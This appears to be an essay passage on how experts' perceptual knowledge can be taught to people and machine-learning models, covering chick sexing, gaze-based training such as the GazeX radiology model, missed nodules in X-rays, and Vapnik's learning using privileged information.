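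| Group | First round correct | Second round correct |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the sheet | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Five professional sexers | 72% | Judged once only |

The professionals scored far below their usual accuracy because the photographs had been chosen to illustrate rare and difficult types. Weighting each type by how often it occurs raises the professionals' expected score to 84.1 per cent and the instructed novices' to 89.8. Professionals can also gently squeeze a live chick to see the bump change shape, which is impossible with a photograph. Biederman and Shiffrar doubt that their novices could match professionals at a hatchery, where much of the skill is manual.

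The novices' mistakes, more than their scores, suggest that they adopted the professionals' cue. Before the instruction, the pictures that novices found hard were mostly different from the ones that professionals found hard, with a correlation across pictures of 0.21. Afterwards the correlation was 0.82, higher than the 0.57 between two halves of the professional group. Novices who had found a different cue that worked would probably have made different mistakes.

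The sheet worked because any adult can tell round from flat. The novices just didn't know where to look, so naming the cue was enough. The same kind of sheet would do less for the "look of the baby", because experienced nurses have not broken it down into a place to look and a shape to look for.

### Learning from sorted examples

None of the professionals remembered seeing such a diagram during training. They had learned by sexing live chicks, which experts then checked, so they had learned largely from verdict labels. They estimated that it took 2.4 months on average to reach 95 per cent accuracy, and two to six years to reach their best. A professional sexes about a million chicks a year, or 200,000 in 2.4 months, but beginners work more slowly and also have to learn how to handle the chicks.

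Much of the later learning concerned rare types. One group of male types made up only 0.58 per cent of males in a large sample. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of rare types, with the critical places marked, could save trainees years of waiting to see them. Their experiment shows that a short description can teach a great deal, but they didn't compare their sheet with an equal amount of practice on labelled photographs, so we can't tell from it how many labels the description replaces.

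People can also learn to read medical images from labels and feedback, as the pigeons did. In *Applying perceptual and adaptive learning techniques for teaching introductory histopathology* (2013), Krasne, Hillman and colleagues had medical students classify microscope images of tissue in short exercises, with feedback after each answer. The students became faster and more accurate.

The order of the examples matters too. In *Practice makes perfect*, Hatala, Brooks and Norman (2003) taught students to diagnose heart conditions from electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity). Some students practised one diagnosis at a time, while others practised on a mixture. The students who practised on a mixture got almost half of the new tracings right, and the others less than a third. A student who sees ten tracings of the same condition in a row already knows the answer and need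 not look for what sets that condition apart. Mixing the examples makes the student compare conditions, and it requires no extra time from the expert who labelled them.

Adding a description to each example may not help unless the learner can see what it refers to. Miyatsu, Gouravajhala and colleagues (2019), in *Feature highlighting enhances learning of a complex natural-science category*, taught people to recognise 12 kinds of rock from photographs. In the first experiment, learners who saw a caption describing the main features of each kind did no better than learners who saw only its name. In two further experiments, the researchers linked the same descriptions to the relevant parts of each picture, and learners who saw these linked descriptions classified new rocks more accurately than learners who saw only the names, both immediately and two days later.

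The words were the same in all three experiments, so the benefit came from connecting them to places in the picture. This supports asking experts to mark the places their rationales describe. A radiologist who writes "ill-defined opacity" could also circle the opacity on the image, which takes only a few seconds, so that a trainee wouldn't have to work out which of many grey shapes she meant.

### Showing learners an expert's gaze

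An eye tracker could supply the circle without the expert having to draw anything. Educational psychologists make videos, called eye movement modelling examples, in which a moving dot or spotlight shows where an expert looked while doing a task, often with her spoken explanation.

Jarodzka, Balslev and colleagues (2012) tested them on medical students in *Conveying clinical reasoning based on visual observation via eye-movement modelling examples*. The students watched videos of infants who might be having seizures, while an expert explained what to notice. One version blurred everything except the part of the infant the expert was looking at. Students who saw this version later searched and interpreted new videos better than students who heard the same explanation without any display of gaze. As with the rocks, learners gained more from the expert's words when they could see what she was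 describing.

*Using eye movement modelling examples to guide visual attention* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) is a meta-analysis of experiments with videos that show learners where an expert looked. On average, the videos led learners to look at the relevant places sooner and for longer. They also improved learning, but by a smaller amount, and a learner who looks where the expert looked may still not know what he is seeing. The effect on learning varied a good deal between studies, partly because learners differ in what they already know.

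The person whose gaze is shown may not need to be an expert. In *Viewing another person's eye movements improves identification of pulmonary nodules in chest x-ray inspection* (2010), Litchfield, Ball and colleagues showed radiographers where someone else had looked on a chest X-ray. Novice radiographers found nodules more accurately after seeing an expert radiologist's search. They also improved after seeing the search of an untrained person who had been looking for nodules. They did not improve when the person had been looking at the X-ray for some other purpose.

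Watching someone else's search may therefore help mainly by drawing attention to places worth checking. That would be useful on a busy shift, but it isn't evidence that the novice has learned to see as the expert does. The researchers thought the benefit might be short-lived. A better test would be to remove the display and check whether novices search new films more like the expert than like the untrained person.

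### Turning gaze into a training signal

Developers who want to train a model on gaze have to convert the recording into something it can predict. The recording is a list of fixations, each with a position and a time. They can use the positions alone, the order in which they occurred, or a heat map of where attention was concentrated. To make a heat map, a program places a soft-edged spot on each fixation and adds the spots together:

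heat at a point = sum over fixations of e^(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is the distance from the point to the fixation, and σ sets the size of the spot. A common choice for σ is one degree of visual angle, about the width of a little finger at arm's length. A fixation then adds 1 at its centre, 0.61 at one degree away and 0.14 at two degrees away.

*Seeing through experts' eyes* (April 2026) describes GazeX, a model that learned from recordings of five radiologists dictating their findings while an eye tracker followed their gaze. The 3,032 recordings yielded more than 30,000 key frames, and the researchers kept about a fifth of the recordings for testing. Each time a radiologist mentioned an abnormality, a program made a heat map of the fixations from the preceding 2.5 seconds and picked out the areas where they clustered.

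Suppose our radiologist looks at the faint patch at the top of the right lung, jumps to the same place on the left, returns to the right and says "opacity at the right apex". If this takes less than 2.5 seconds, the program finds two areas. It makes a short video with one frame for each area, in order, and a final frame showing both. The training then sets three kinds of exercise:

1. Given a written finding, GazeX predicts where the radiologist looked.
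2. Given the film, it learns to follow her path across it.
3. Given the frames in shuffled order, it restores the order in which she looked.

The speech makes the gaze much easier to interpret, because if the gaze pauses for a long time just before the word "opacity", the pause probably relates to the opacity. The order of the gaze can also preserve a comparison that a report leaves out. On films with an opacity at the base of the left lung, GazeX went from the left side to the right, as the radiologists had.

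After this training, the researchers adapted GazeX to write reports, answer questions about films and locate findings. They compared its reports with radiologists' reports on 14 categories of finding, and it scored 0.460, where 1 means that it mentioned every finding the radiologists did and no others. It answered 65.1 per cent of the questions correctly, the best combined result among the models compared, including some up to 16 times its size, but several of those models had no training on that collection of questions. The boxes it drew to locate findings overlapped with the correct areas 42 per cent more, on average, than those of two groups of earlier models, and it did about as well as a model trained on boxes that people had drawn.

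GazeX also predicted gaze well. On recordings held back from training, its predicted positions correlated 0.63 with the radiologists', both horizontally and vertically. The correlations were 0.44 and 0.37 for Qwen2-VL, the general model from which the researchers built GazeX. To make the comparison fair, they had trained Qwen2-VL on boxes made from the same gaze recordings. Its lower scores therefore suggest that GazeX benefited from learning the path and order of the radiologists' gaze as well as the places they looked.

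### What the GazeX results leave open

None of these comparisons shows how much the radiologists' gaze contributed to GazeX's verdicts. When the researchers removed each of the three exercises in turn, the model's findings became less accurate, most of all without the path or the order. But each removal also took away both practice with chest X-rays and text connecting findings to places, and almost any sensible extra practice might have helped.

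A fairer control would keep all three exercises and change only the gaze. One model would train on the real recordings, and a second on recordings from other films with the same finding. A third would train on boxes around the area named in the report, visited in the fixed order that students learn from textbooks. If the second model did as well as the first, GazeX would have learned where radiologists usually look for a finding such as an opacity, which is useful but could come from a textbook. If the third did as well, developers would have little need to record gaze.

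The control matters because radiologists' gaze patterns are so similar. The researchers compared heat maps made by five radiologists for 41 films and found an average similarity above 0.9, where 1 means identical maps. GazeX reached 0.89 with the two radiologists it matched best. But everyone who reads a chest X-ray spends most of the time on the lungs and heart, so maps of two different patients' films would also look fairly alike. GazeX's map for a film should resemble the radiologists' maps for that film more than their maps for other films.

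GazeX's path across a film is also an output, like a written rationale, so the model's verdict may still depend on something else, such as the white square in the corner. The researchers present the path as evidence that a radiologist can inspect, but they haven't yet measured whether radiologists who use it miss fewer findings.

Pathologists leave a similar trail when they move around a digital slide and zoom in. *Pathology-CoT* (2025) describes a program that records these movements in ordinary viewing software. A language model drafts a reason for each stop, a person checks it, and the result is used to train a system that chooses areas of the slide and then reasons about them. On lymph nodes from a Swedish collection, the system detected 97.6 per cent of the cases in which cancer had spread, more than OpenAI's o3 model, which had not learned from such records. That comparison can't separate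 the value of the pathologists' movements from the value of the checked reasons. But recording the movements takes none of the pathologists' time, so even a small benefit could justify it.

### Looking at a nodule and missing it

Radiologists often don't notice what they look at, so their gaze is an imperfect record of what they perceive. In *Visual scanning, pattern recognition and decision-making in pulmonary nodule detection*, Kundel, Nodine and Carmody (1978) tracked readers' eyes as they searched for lung nodules, and sorted the missed nodules by how long the readers had looked at them. The readers had never looked close enough to about 30 per cent of the missed nodules to see them. They had looked briefly at another 25 per cent, and had looked at the remaining 45 per cent for long enough that the researchers attributed the misses to errors of decision.

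So about 70 per cent of the missed nodules had been in view. The study was small, and the distinction between failing to recognise a nodule and dismissing it depends on an assumption about how long recognition takes. A reader who stares at a patch for a full second may still see only rib, as the trainee Ben did.

In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (Drew, Võ and Wolfe, 2013), 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The last case included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists didn't report it, and 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. They were looking for small white nodules, and the gorilla was dark. What they noticed depended on what they were looking for, which a gaze record doesn't include.

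Experts can also notice things without looking straight at them. *Expertise Differences in the Comprehension of Visualizations* (Gegenfurtner, Lehtinen and Säljö, 2011) combined 296 results from eye-tracking studies in several professions. Experts looked at the relevant part of a picture sooner than novices, moved their eyes farther between fixations and held each fixation for less time. The researchers attribute this partly to experts taking in more through peripheral vision. If our radiologist sees that the left apex is clear while looking at the middle of the film, her gaze record will show no fixation on the apex.

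A gaze record can still contain something that the verdict leaves out. Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski (1990) showed readers the places on a chest X-ray where their own eyes had lingered, and these readers then found more nodules than readers who only took a second look. Their eyes had apparently responded to something they had not reported. Later attempts to repeat the benefit have had mixed results, but the finding suggests a use for recordings that GazeX's method discards. A model trained only on gaze that precedes a spoken finding never learns from long looks that led to no report. A developer could collect those places and use a second radiologist's reading or a later CT scan to check what was there.

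### Describing a handwritten 5 as a warrior

Gaze records show where an expert looked but not what the expert saw there. Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist tried recording appearances in words that no technical report would contain. In *A new learning paradigm* (2009), they argued that teachers give students more than examples, and that a learning program should also be able to use a teacher's explanations, comments and comparisons, even though it won't have them for new cases. They called this learning using privileged information.

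In their best-known experiment, a program learned to tell handwritten 5s from 8s in blurry 10-by-10-pixel images. An independent expert wrote a poetic description of each training digit. The researchers turned each description into 21 scores, such as 0 to 5 for consisting of two parts, 0 to 3 for tilting to the right and 0 to 2 for aggressiveness (Gavrilov 2012, *SVM+*). In a second set of descriptions, one digit was "a sportsman or a warrior" and 40 years old. According to Garg's notes on a lecture by Vapnik (2013, *COS 511*), these descriptions were really about the person who might have written the digit.

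The program gives each image a score, which should be positive for one digit and negative for the other. If the label y is +1 or −1, training requires that

y × score(image) ≥ 1 − slack

The slack is how far the program may fall short on that image. A badly written 5 needs a lot of slack, and training tries to keep the total low. An ordinary program has to work out a separate slack for every image, so 100 images bring 100 extra unknowns. Vapnik's version, called SVM+, calculates the slack from the description:

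slack = weighted sum of the description's scores + a constant

In its simplest form, that leaves 22 unknowns to estimate for the slack, a weight for each of the 21 scores plus a constant. If the descriptions show which digits are hard to read, the program can allow more slack for those digits and learn the boundary from the rest. It classifies new cases from the image alone, so a description can't leak the answer during a test.

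In theory, if the descriptions predict the slack well, the program needs far fewer training examples. Vapnik's *Learning with Nontrivial Teacher* gives the example of 32 instead of 1,000. The experiment used at most about 100 training digits, and adding the descriptions reduced errors compared with labels alone. Vapnik and Vashist also tried using the original 28-by-28-pixel images as the extra information. The poetic descriptions helped more, although the sharper images contained far more detail.

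Lapin, Hein and Schiele (2013), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, repeated the comparison with labels alone and got similar error rates, so the result is real. But they also proved that an ordinary program can produce the same classifier as SVM+ from just the images and labels if each training image has the right weight, which determines how much a mistake on that image counts. SVM+ therefore reduces "a sportsman or a warrior" to a single weight for that digit, and doesn't learn to see the digit as a warrior or even as having two parts.

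Experts can supply such a number more directly. Lapin and colleagues asked three people to rate the same blurry digits on a five-point scale from one digit to the other, and averaged 16 ratings for each of 100 digits. Weighting the digits by these ratings reduced errors when there were few training digits, but the benefit shrank as the number grew. When they added copies of each digit shifted by one pixel in every direction, weighting by the ratings did at least as well as labels alone for every number of training digits, and its performance came fairly close to that of the poetic descriptions.

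Even this may be a poor use of people's time. The 100 digits needed 1,600 ratings, and a person can label a digit about as fast as rate one, so the same effort could have produced 1,600 labelled digits. The original experiment also tuned the program's settings on a very large set of labelled digits, far more than it used for training. A developer who had those labels would train on them. Researchers have since tried newer methods of the same family on four real-world datasets and found no improvement from information available only in training.

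Asking an expert for more than a label could be more worthwhile when cases are rare. A hospital can't find another 1,600 babies with an uncommon bowel disease to label, but it can ask a nurse how typical each of its 30 cases looked. If she also marks where on the baby she saw the sign, a model can use her answers to learn where to look and how much weight to give each case.
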